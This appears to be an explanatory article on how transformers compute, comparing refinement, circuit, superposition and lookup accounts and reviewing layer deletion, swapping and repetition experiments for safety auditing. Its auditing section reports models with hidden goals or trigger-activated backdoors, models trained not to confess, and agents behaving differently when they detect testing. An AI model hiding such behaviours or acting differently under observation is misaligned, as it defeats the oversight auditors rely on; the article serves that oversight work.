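# How transformers compute: four competing accounts and what each means for safety auditing

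## What a transformer computes, and four accounts of how

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce predictions. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what those weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the weights do by studying the network's internal parts. They have described the computation in four ways: as gradual refinement of a guess, as circuits of specialised parts, as many features packed into shared dimensions, and as lookup in a large table of stored patterns.

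Each account implies a different choice of which parts inside a model a safety auditor should examine, and a different explanation for why removing a part might change nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical standard for judging the accounts. Understanding a network, by this standard, means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

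### One token's path through the model

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each next token from the tokens before it. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", and assuming each word is one token, the model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines a version that also adds a vector encoding the token's position. The resulting vector, often several thousand numbers long, is the starting value of that token's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output.

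A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. At each position, it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the final token, "is", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Positions after the one being updated get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero. The output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs. One head might put most of its weight on "France" and copy something about France to the position of "is".

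*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates an attention head's computation into two parts. The queries and keys determine which token the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. An auditor who sees only that a head attends to "France" therefore knows where the information comes from but not what it is.

The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. For a single token, the whole layer comes to

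h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's residual stream on entering layer l. The term a(l) is the attention output, the only one of the three through which layer l can bring in information from other tokens. The term m(l) is the MLP output. In the standard arrangement the MLP reads h(l) + a(l), so it acts on what attention has just fetched. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part reads it, a step called layer normalisation, which the equation leaves out.)

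The equation only adds to h(l), so what one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later part adds its negative. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus every attention and MLP output. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, an auditor can split the logit for "Paris" into a contribution from each part of the model, once the scale set by the final normalisation is fixed. The embedding's own contribution can carry only what the current token implies about the next one. In Elhage and colleagues' example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

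### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. In the older design, it has an input vector and an output vector. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input vector, which measures how strongly that direction is present, and sets negative results to zero. It then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

Current models mostly use a gated form. Shazeer introduced the most common one, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors, a gate vector g and an input vector u, and one output vector w. Given the normalised residual stream x, it adds

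Swish(g·x) × (u·x) × w

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Swish is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, but it dips slightly below zero in between.

The product makes these neurons harder to describe than the old ones. If g·x is 4 and u·x is 3, the neuron adds about 11.8 times w. If u·x is −3 instead, it subtracts the same amount. If g·x is −1 and u·x is 3, it subtracts about 0.8 times w. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an example in which the gate vector stands for "a verb should come next" and the input and output vectors both stand for the token "review". When the model predicts a verb, the neuron amplifies whatever evidence the stream already holds for or against "review". When the model weakly predicts something other than a verb, the neuron counteracts that evidence.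 An auditor who collects only the texts with the highest positive activation will see one of these cases and miss the rest.

### Ablation, KL divergence and probes

Suppose the intact model, given the prompt about France, assigns probability 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". To test whether the head that attends to "France" matters, an auditor can ablate it by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average output over many other prompts, and then run the model again. The average is often safer, because the later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal use. Say the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.

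KL divergence puts a number on that change. For each token, take the original probability times the logarithm of the original probability over the new one, and add up the results:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In this example it detects a shift that an accuracy count would miss, because "Paris" is still the top answer. The measure is not symmetric. Exchanging the two distributions here gives 0.31, so a report should specify the direction. It should also specify which prompts were averaged, because a part that matters on only one prompt in a million can have an average KL divergence near zero, and that prompt may be the one the auditor cares about.

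A small effect may also be due to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, warns of this. Ablation can therefore understate what a part does when the model is intact.

A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. An auditor might record the residual stream at layer 20 for a thousand statements, half of them true and half false, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from each vector whether the statement is true. If the regression does well on statements it was not fitted to, something correlated with truth is easy to decode at that layer. This could be sentence length, if the false statements happen to be longer. Even a probe free of such confounds doesn't show that the model uses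 the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### What an audit from the inside tries to establish

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. An auditor may look for a hidden goal, such as a secret loyalty to some government, or a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger). The auditor may also want to find out whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, or why an agent took a given action.

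Testing outputs can expose any of these, and when it does the evidence is strong, but a clean result does not rule them out. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^25 possible forms, so no test suite will find the right one by chance. A refusal looks the same whether or not the model has the knowledge. An agent that leaves a forbidden file alone may be following the rule, or may have detected signs that someone is watching. Asking the model is not reliable either. Sheshadri and colleagues train models to have hidden behaviours and then train them not to confess.

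Models can also behave better or worse in tests than in real use, which makes their scores a poor guide to deployment. Taylor (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute report *Loss of Oversight*, concludes that this difference already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report agents that did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations, apparently because they misjudged what the test was for.

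Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, therefore argue for white-box access, meaning access to weights, activations and gradients. This lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The three also want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results, which may reveal a planted behaviour with less effort than any study of activations. But how useful access is depends on the methods auditors have. Taylor reports that developers have begun to deploy simple tools such as linear probes, while more advanced ones are still too immature for broad safety-critical use.

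### The four accounts

On the refinement view, the update each layer adds in the residual stream equation corrects a running guess about the next token, and the guess improves with depth. Balef and colleagues trace the idea to work by Greff and colleagues in 2017 and Jastrzębski and colleagues in 2018 on residual networks, an older family in which layers also add to their input. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied it to language models in 2020 by reading intermediate states of the residual stream as guesses. If the view is right, layers should tolerate reordering. Let f and g be the updates that two neighbouring layers make. In the normal order the result is h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)); with the layers swapped it is h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). If each update is a small correction, both are close to h + f(h) + g(h), so swapping the layers should do little harm. A model that broke down whenever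 two middle layers were swapped would be hard to reconcile with this view. Tolerating the swap is weaker evidence for the view, because two layers that do unrelated jobs in separate directions of the stream would also tolerate it.

On the circuit view, specific parts of a model, connected in a specific order, carry out an algorithm. The idea comes from research on image models, and Elhage and colleagues brought it to transformers in 2021, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Their best-known example is the induction head. A head in one layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The order matters because the second head would have no marks to search if its layer came first. If the circuit view is right, a small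 set of parts suffices for a given behaviour, and the behaviour should survive when everything else is ablated. If it survives only when the set includes most of the model, the account explains very little.

On the superposition account, models store more features than their vectors have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more if they may overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that models are under pressure to use this extra room, because halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions. Members of the same group developed the idea in a 2022 paper. Three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, show how it can work. When one is active, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along the other two gives −0.5, which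 a function that zeroes negative numbers removes. When two are active, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. When all three are active, the vectors cancel, so the scheme works only if features are rarely active together. If the account is right, single neurons should be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. This has to be tested on neurons rather than on single dimensions of the residual stream, because the stream's axes could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, without changing the model's behaviour. Polysemantic neurons would not prove superposition, since a model with few features could still spread each one over several neurons. But if most neurons turned out to have one clear function, that would count against superposition, at least within MLPs.

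According to the lookup view, much of the model matches stored patterns and returns stored outputs. Gerstner and Schütze credit this idea to Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 described neurons as a key-value memory. A neuron's input vector is the key that a context may match, and its output vector is the value returned. If the model matches stored patterns one by one, deleting the entry for "Paris" should remove that answer without changing the model's answer for the capital of Spain, and inputs that resemble nothing in training should get poor answers. The account would fail if each fact depended on thousands of neurons that also served thousands of other facts.

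### Where the accounts fit together and where they conflict

These accounts often describe the same computation at different levels. For example, a neuron might respond to "capital" together with "France" and add a vector favouring "Paris". This neuron is an entry in a table, and the directions it reads may overlap with many others. It also forms a circuit with the attention head that brought "France" to the last position, and the vector it adds refines the guess about the next token. Balef and colleagues call the circuit and refinement hypotheses "non-competing". They studied models for tabular data, which differ from language models in training and structure, so their logical point that the hypotheses are compatible applies to language models more safely than their measurements do.

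The accounts conflict when an auditor has to interpret a particular result. Suppose ablating a layer leaves a dangerous behaviour intact. On the circuit view, the layer is probably not part of the mechanism. On the refinement view, it may have been doing the same work as neighbouring layers, which can still produce the behaviour without it, so ruling it out would be a mistake.

The circuits and superposition accounts differ on what the parts of the computation are. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not its natural units. If they are right, a circuit diagram with neurons as its nodes groups unrelated features together, and the auditor first needs a way to separate them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features). Superposition also complicates the lookup account, because deleting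 one entry does some damage to others that share its directions.

The lookup and circuit accounts differ most in what they predict for new inputs. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers to add modulo 100. A model could store the answer to each pair it saw in training, or it could carry out a procedure for adding them. Both methods give the same answers on the training pairs, but only the procedure also works on pairs held back from training. Similarly, a model that refuses every harmful request in a safety audit's test set may have a general mechanism for refusing, or it may only be matching those requests against a long list of similar ones it has seen.

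## Testing layers by deleting, swapping and repeating them

If the refinement view is right, a model should still work after two neighbouring middle layers are swapped. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, ran similar tests on image classifiers a year before the first transformer. They trained a residual network of 54 blocks to classify small photographs, then deleted one block at a time without retraining, so that the deleted block's input passed straight to the next block. Accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest drop when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image. They also trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance.

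Deleting more blocks from the residual network, or swapping more randomly chosen pairs, raised its error smoothly. The error was still only about 0.2 with 10 of the 54 blocks deleted.

Veit and colleagues attribute this to the many paths a residual network contains from input to output. A signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Deleting a block destroys the half that go through it and leaves the rest, whereas VGG has a single path and any deletion breaks it. Over 95% of the paths in the 54-block network go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the training signal weakens with every block it crosses, so most of it came through shorter paths, 10 to 34 layers long in a network of 110 layers. Veit and colleagues conclude that the network behaves like an ensemble of many fairly shallow networks.

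Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explain the same results differently. They propose that an early block makes a noisy estimate of some representation and the next few blocks refine it, so losing one refinement does little harm. Both explanations fit the deletion results. Working out what each test changes helps show which tests could distinguish them.

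### Why the tests can disagree

Let f and g again be the updates that two neighbouring layers add to the residual stream h. Write J_g for the Jacobian of g, the matrix that gives the shift in g's output when its input shifts slightly. If the updates are small, the pair's normal output is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) ≈ h + f + g + J_g f

with everything on the right evaluated at h. In the opposite order the output is about h + f + g + J_f g. Subtracting one from the other leaves J_g f − J_f g. Both updates have cancelled, and only their influence on each other remains. Deleting f leaves h + g, so the change is f + J_g f, which includes the whole of f's update.

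Swapping two layers can leave a model's output unchanged even when both layers matter. Suppose the input is a single number x, layer f adds 0.1 times its input, and layer g adds 0.2 times its input. Applying both in either order gives 1.1 × 1.2 × x = 1.32x, but deleting f gives 1.2x and deleting g gives 1.1x.

| Test | What runs | Result | Intact minus altered output, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
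| None | f, then g | 1.32x | 0 |
| Interchange | g, then f | 1.32x | J_g f − J_f g |
| Deletion of f | g | 1.2x | f + J_g f |
| Replacement of g by f | f, then f | 1.21x | (g − f) + (J_g − J_f) f |
| Parallel running, updates added | f and g on the same input | 1.3x | J_g f |
| Repetition of f | f, f, then g | 1.452x | −(f + J_f f + J_g f) |

The same case exposes a weakness in counting paths. Multiplying out 1.1 × 1.2 gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.02, one term for each of the four paths. Deleting f destroys half the paths but only 0.12 of the 1.32, so the number of surviving paths says little about how much of the output survives. (Real layers are not linear, and their outputs do not split into paths this neatly.)

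A layer can also be safe to delete but unsafe to swap. Suppose layer f adds a vector only when its input contains a feature that layer g writes. In the normal order f runs before g, so it adds nothing and deleting it is harmless. After a swap, f receives the feature and adds a vector that the later layers have never received at that point. In the formulas, f is zero at h but J_f g is not.

### Running the tests

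1. Choose the prompts. They should include ordinary text, the tasks the model performs in use, and prompts that bear on the behaviour under audit. Run the intact model and save its full next-token distribution at every position.
2. Change the layers and leave all weights otherwise frozen. For deletion, pass the layer's input on as its output. For interchange, exchange two layers so that each still runs once. For replacement, load a copy of one layer's weights into the other's place, and do this in both directions, since the results differ. For parallel running, give several layers the same input and combine their updates, noting whether by adding or averaging. For repetition, feed a layer or block its own output. The change has to apply at every token, including earlier ones, or later tokens will attend to keys and values from the intact model.
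3. Compute the KL divergence from the intact to the altered distribution at each position, the share of top predictions that stay the same, and accuracy on the tasks. Keep the value for every prompt as well as the mean.
4. Run controls. Compare each swap with the deletion of one of the two layers, and each chosen layer with several picked at random. Adding random noise as large as the layer's usual update shows how much damage any disturbance of that size would do. On multiple-choice tasks, compare accuracy with guessing.

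### What language models tolerate

In an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad, Lee and colleagues made the broadest survey in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). The June 2025 version covers sixteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using one million tokens of random text from the Pile, a public training corpus. They deleted each layer and swapped each adjacent pair, reporting the main results for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also matched each swap with a deletion, so a swap that gave the order 1-2-4-3-5 was paired with a deletion that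 gave 1-2-4-5. Without fine-tuning, models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the most likely next token.

That range is for the network's interior layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined predictions in every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle, swapping did less harm than deleting, as expected from the derivation when neighbouring layers have little influence on each other.

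From this pattern and some further measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages.

- *Detokenisation.* Early layers join pieces of words and names into units. Attention there falls mostly on the last few tokens, and one early head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the first pieces of a word to its last piece.
- *Feature engineering.* Layers up to about the middle build up properties of the context. A probe for whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences does best near the middle, while the next-token guess is still very uncertain.
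- *Prediction ensembling.* From about halfway, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and the guess narrows.
- *Residual sharpening.* In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber the ones that raise it.

The deletions and swaps support a boundary near each end of the model. The evidence for dividing the middle layers into stages is weaker, because it comes from measurements that rise and fall at similar depths. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can share a layer, and that single tokens may take different routes. An auditor could use the stages to decide where to look first for a feature, but should not rule out a layer because it belongs to the wrong stage.

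### Shuffled layers and copied layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) went further than swapping neighbouring layers and rearranged the whole middle of a model. They kept the first and last few layers of Llama2-7B in place and skipped the layers between, reversed them, shuffled them (averaging over ten random orders), ran them in parallel, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer. They did the same with BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and tested both models on standard benchmarks.

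Running layers in random order harmed Llama2-7B less than reversing them, and reversing them harmed it less than skipping them. Layers evidently still contribute something useful when they run in the wrong place. Repeating the centre layer did by far the most damage, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing.

The result for copies counts against one form of the refinement view, in which each middle layer applies much the same improving step. If that were so, ten copies of one layer would substitute well for ten different layers, and skipping layers would do more damage. Suppose instead that ten layers each add a vector of length r, in ten perpendicular directions. Skipping the first nine loses a vector of length 3r. Running the tenth in their place loses the same 3r and adds 9r in the tenth layer's direction, for a total error of about 9.5r. This assumes that the copied layer adds the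 same vector every time, which is only roughly true. But it matches the activations Sun and colleagues observed, where repeating a layer made the residual stream drift away from the states the full model produces, while skipping layers kept the usual pattern.

Running layers in parallel gave performance between that of reversing them and skipping them. Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs, and when they fed the average back through the same layers several times, performance recovered to nearly that of running the layers in random order. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have produced the input they depend on. The averaging itself may also explain the result, since averaging M layers shrinks each update to 1/M of its size, and it takes about M passes to restore the total.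 Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help distinguish the two explanations.

Performance fell more on mathematics than on most other tasks. In one example from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the parallel model set up the correct sums for a shopping bill but miscalculated 42 × 3 as 142. Performance on commonsense tasks declined more gradually. Mistral-7B's results resembled Llama's, but Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes in layer order, so tolerance in one model family cannot be assumed in another.

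### When the tests choose different layers

Companies delete layers to make models cheaper to run, so they need a way to find the layers whose removal does the least damage. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a single-author preprint from May, compares replacement and interchange as ways to find them. Garcia measures both by mean KL divergence from the intact model and, for replacement, uses the direction with the higher divergence.

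Garcia tested replacement on all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The KL was below 0.10 for 98 pairs, and below 0.05 for 18 of those. The closest pairs lay almost entirely within layers 4 to 8 (counting from zero), while the KL exceeded 2.0 for every pair that included the first or last layer. For the closest pairs in this model, interchange and replacement gave similar values.

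Interchange and replacement gave different results in Qwen3-8B. Among 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, interchanging the two layers kept the KL divergence below 0.10 for 18 pairs, while replacing one with the other never did. Interchanging layers 25 and 26 gave a KL of 0.056, while putting one in the other's place gave 0.334. These two layers do different work, but their order hardly matters, much like f and g in the scalar case.

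The choice of test then decides which layer looks safe to remove. For Qwen3-8B, interchange pointed to layer 17 and replacement to layer 32. The table gives perplexity on a 5,000-word text after removal, with percentages recomputed from the perplexities. (Garcia's own figures for Qwen are slightly lower, for example 2.5% where 12.42 against 12.09 gives 2.7%.)

| Model and intact perplexity | Basis for choosing layers | One layer removed | Three layers removed |
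|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 12.09 | Interchange | 12.42 (+2.7%) | 13.35 (+10.4%) |
| | Replacement | 13.47 (+11.4%) | 17.94 (+48.4%) |
| | Random | 12.91 (+6.8%) | 14.20 (+17.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8.31 | Interchange | 9.07 (+9.1%) | 11.65 (+40.2%) |
| | Replacement | 9.07 (+9.1%) | 11.55 (+39.0%) |
| | Random | 9.99 (+20.2%) | 11.66 (+40.3%) |

On Qwen3-8B, using the replacement test to choose which layers to remove worked worse than choosing them at random. On Llama-3.1-8B the two tests tied, and with three layers removed both did only marginally better than the random choice. Each random row is a single draw, which makes it a weak control. Still, the gap between the two tests on Qwen is too large to be noise from the choice of text, because their 95% intervals do not overlap at three layers.

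Garcia also reports that interchange was never more disruptive than replacement in any tested pair of layers. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's results for small models, several of which had average ratios of interchange to replacement above 1. An auditor should measure both rather than assume that either is less disruptive.

Two further results suggest that layers that pass these tests are not duplicates. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gap between replacement and interchange grew from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end, so training made replacing one layer with another harder relative to swapping the two. Averaging the weights of layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the model's closest pair, raised perplexity by 677%.

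### A small change to the stream can matter a great deal

Running the model once for every deleted layer is slow, so many studies instead compare the residual stream before and after each layer. They call a layer unimportant if the stream's direction barely changes, usually measuring the change as one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that cosine similarity can fail completely as a measure of a layer's importance. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any importance score above zero, however small, they construct a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. The transformer answers everything correctly with that layer and everything incorrectly without it, because later layers amplify the tiny change the layer makes.

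Real models show a milder version. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, has a low score, yet when it was deleted the model lost 66% of its accuracy on average over ten datasets and did no better than guessing on one science test. This also shows that not all middle layers are dispensable. Across the middle layers, the score correlated moderately with the effect of deletion on performance in Pythia (−0.46) and weakly in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15).

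Hinostroza and colleagues measure a layer's relevance as the share of above-chance accuracy that deleting it removes. If deleting a layer lowers accuracy from 85% to 55% on a four-choice test, where guessing would give 25%, its relevance is 0.5. The results depend heavily on the task, so a claim that a layer is unimportant needs to name the task. Deleting block 14 of OLMo reduced performance by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on programming problems. Deleting block 23 of Mistral improved performance on mathematics by about 25% and worsened it on programming by about 6%.

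### Repeating layers

If each layer refines a guess, repeating some layers might refine it further. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, using Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3 8B without changing any weights. They tested plain repetition on Gemma 2 2B by running a block of layers three times, trying every possible start and end layer. Every version scored below the intact model on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

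They then averaged each looped state with the earlier ones. With one extra pass, the new state is h + u/2, where h is the ordinary state at the end of the block and u is what another pass would add. Looping layers 10 to 13 this way raised Gemma 2 2B's WinoGrande score from 68.75% to 69.53%. Its GSM8K score rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, or to 26.4% with another averaging rule. Llama gained slightly on some tests and lost slightly on others.

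Lys and colleagues take this as confirmation of the refinement view, but the results are too weak to confirm it. Only one gain, the 26.4% on GSM8K, exceeds the reported margin of error. They also chose the layers using WinoGrande, so the gain there comes partly from that selection. In favour of their reading, random noise of the same size usually did worse than the looped updates, which suggests that a second pass carries some useful information. But the averaging also keeps the state close to where it would have been without the second pass.

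Repetition worked better in experiments by Lad and colleagues, who ran each layer in a five-layer block twice in succession. Doing this in the later half of the model made the final prediction more concentrated, and doing it around 80–90% of the way through also improved benchmark scores. This fits their idea that late layers sharpen an existing guess. However, a more concentrated prediction is not necessarily better, since a model can become more confident in a wrong answer. All of these experiments used models trained to run each layer once, and a model trained to loop may behave quite differently.

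### Removing deep layers, and what it does to reasoning

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, connected the layers on either side, and usually "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen. Removing the deepest layers, except the last, worked nearly as well after healing.

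The architecture itself may make deep layers easier to delete, whatever they compute. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) proves that the residual stream grows in proportion to depth in transformers that normalise the input to each part, as most current ones do. As the stream grows, an update of a given size changes its direction less, so late layers have less effect on that direction.

Healing limits what an auditor can learn from such a result because it changes the model's weights. If a behaviour survives in the healed model, the remaining layers may have learned to produce it during fine-tuning. An auditor trying to locate the behaviour in the original model can therefore use only the test without healing.

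Other measures got worse even while MMLU scores stayed stable. Even after healing, prediction error on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, and scores fell on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, when any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge while deeper ones matter for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues dispute part of this. When they chose which layers to remove by measuring the loss of accuracy, Llama 3 8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone, so some of the apparent need for every layer came from a poor method of choosing which to remove.

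Deleting layers seems more dangerous for long reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied models that improve their answers by writing out more reasoning first. Removing even one or two layers could make performance collapse on long reasoning problems while scores on knowledge tests held steady, and supervised fine-tuning did not restore it. Compounding errors are one possible cause. If a deletion adds a 1% chance of an unrecovered mistake at each step, a 10-step answer has a 90% chance of avoiding such mistakes, but a 200-step answer has only a 13% chance. A KL divergence averaged over single tokens would barely reflect this difference.

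Studies disagree on whether mathematical ability is spread over many layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) deleted layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that a multiple-choice mathematics test was sensitive to deletions across more of the network's depth than HellaSwag was. Deleting early layers lowered the mathematics score by up to 6 percentage points, and deletions into the middle of the network also lowered it. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on problems that require a worked answer, and found that in most of them the ability depended on a few specific layers. The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since choosing an option exposes less of the reasoning than writing it out. The second study also found that the same layers stayed critical after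 instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. If that holds more widely, an auditor who has mapped a base model can reuse part of the map for models trained from it, at least for mathematics. The finding does not justify reusing the map for a behaviour that the later training introduced.

### Reading the results in an audit

The evidence favours a modest form of the refinement view. Middle layers mostly make additions that later layers can use in several orders, and removing one layer often leaves the final prediction unchanged. The experiments with copies contradict the stronger claim that these layers repeat the same operation. Veit and colleagues' ensemble fairly describes the tolerance to removal and reordering, but shuffling layers harms arithmetic more than commonsense reasoning, so some computations do depend on long, ordered paths.

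The circuit view is compatible with a small average drop in performance when layers are deleted, swapped or repeated. An induction head needs another head to run before it, but only some tokens in ordinary text require copying from earlier in the prompt, so averaging over all tokens dilutes any drop. To test for a circuit, an auditor has to use prompts that need it. Even then, finding no effect is weak evidence against the circuit, because later layers may compensate for the missing part.

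These tests provide little evidence for or against superposition. If layer f writes in directions that layer g does not read, J_g f is zero, and if the reverse is also true, the two layers commute. This can happen whether the model has more features than dimensions or fewer.

If the lookup view is right, deleting a layer of stored entries should badly damage the few inputs that need those entries and barely affect the rest. Losing one small refinement should instead slightly damage many inputs. Both patterns can produce the same mean KL. Garcia's results hint at a tail of badly affected inputs, since substituting layers 4 and 6 of GPT-2 Medium for each other gave a mean KL of 0.042 and a maximum of 1.00.

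Suppose an auditor deletes a layer and finds a KL of 0.001 on 9,999 prompts in 10,000 and 5 on the remaining one. The mean is only about 0.0015, but the layer matters on some inputs, and the auditor should read those inputs before calling it redundant. They may share a name, a language or a trigger phrase, or they may be odd strings on which the model is fragile anyway. Deleting neighbouring layers and, separately, adding noise of equal size helps to distinguish these cases. If the same prompts change every time, they are probably fragile. If they change only when this layer is deleted, the layer probably does something specific for them, though finding out what it does requires finer tools than deletion.

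A random sample can miss the rare prompts that depend on a layer. If one prompt in 10,000 depends on it, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing none, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 prompts. A planted trigger may not appear in any sample of ordinary text, however large, so an auditor who suspects one needs prompts designed to test for it.

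## Reading intermediate predictions: do later layers only refine the answer?

Deleting or swapping a layer shows how much a model depends on it, but not what the prediction looked like partway through. On the refinement view, the model has a guess at every layer, and the guess improves with depth. An auditor can check this with a lens, a method that turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction over tokens.

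### What the refinement view predicts

Take the residual stream h after some layer, skip all the layers that remain, and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding straight away. This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Let L(h) be the loss at that point, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. If the next layer adds a small update f(h), then

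L(h + f(h)) ≈ L(h) + f(h) · ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so to first order, a layer changes the loss by the dot product of its output and the gradient. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' version of the refinement view, a layer that refines the guess has a negative dot product, which means that its output lowers the loss to first order. Greff and colleagues had earlier described refinement in terms of the representation instead of the loss. If successive blocks all estimate the same quantity, with errors that average to zero, then a block's update should also average to zero over many inputs.

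The table follows an invented model with three possible next tokens for "The capital of France is".

| After layer | Logits for "Paris", "Lyon", "the" | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Lyon" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 3, 2, 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. After layer 10 that is (−0.89, 0.11, 0.79). The next ten layers add (2, 1, 0) to the logits, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.68, but it falls by 1.38. For the last ten layers the formula predicts a fall of 2.16, but the loss falls by 0.83. Because the formula overstates the fall for large steps, it is a reasonable test of one layer's small update but a poor test of a whole block of layers.

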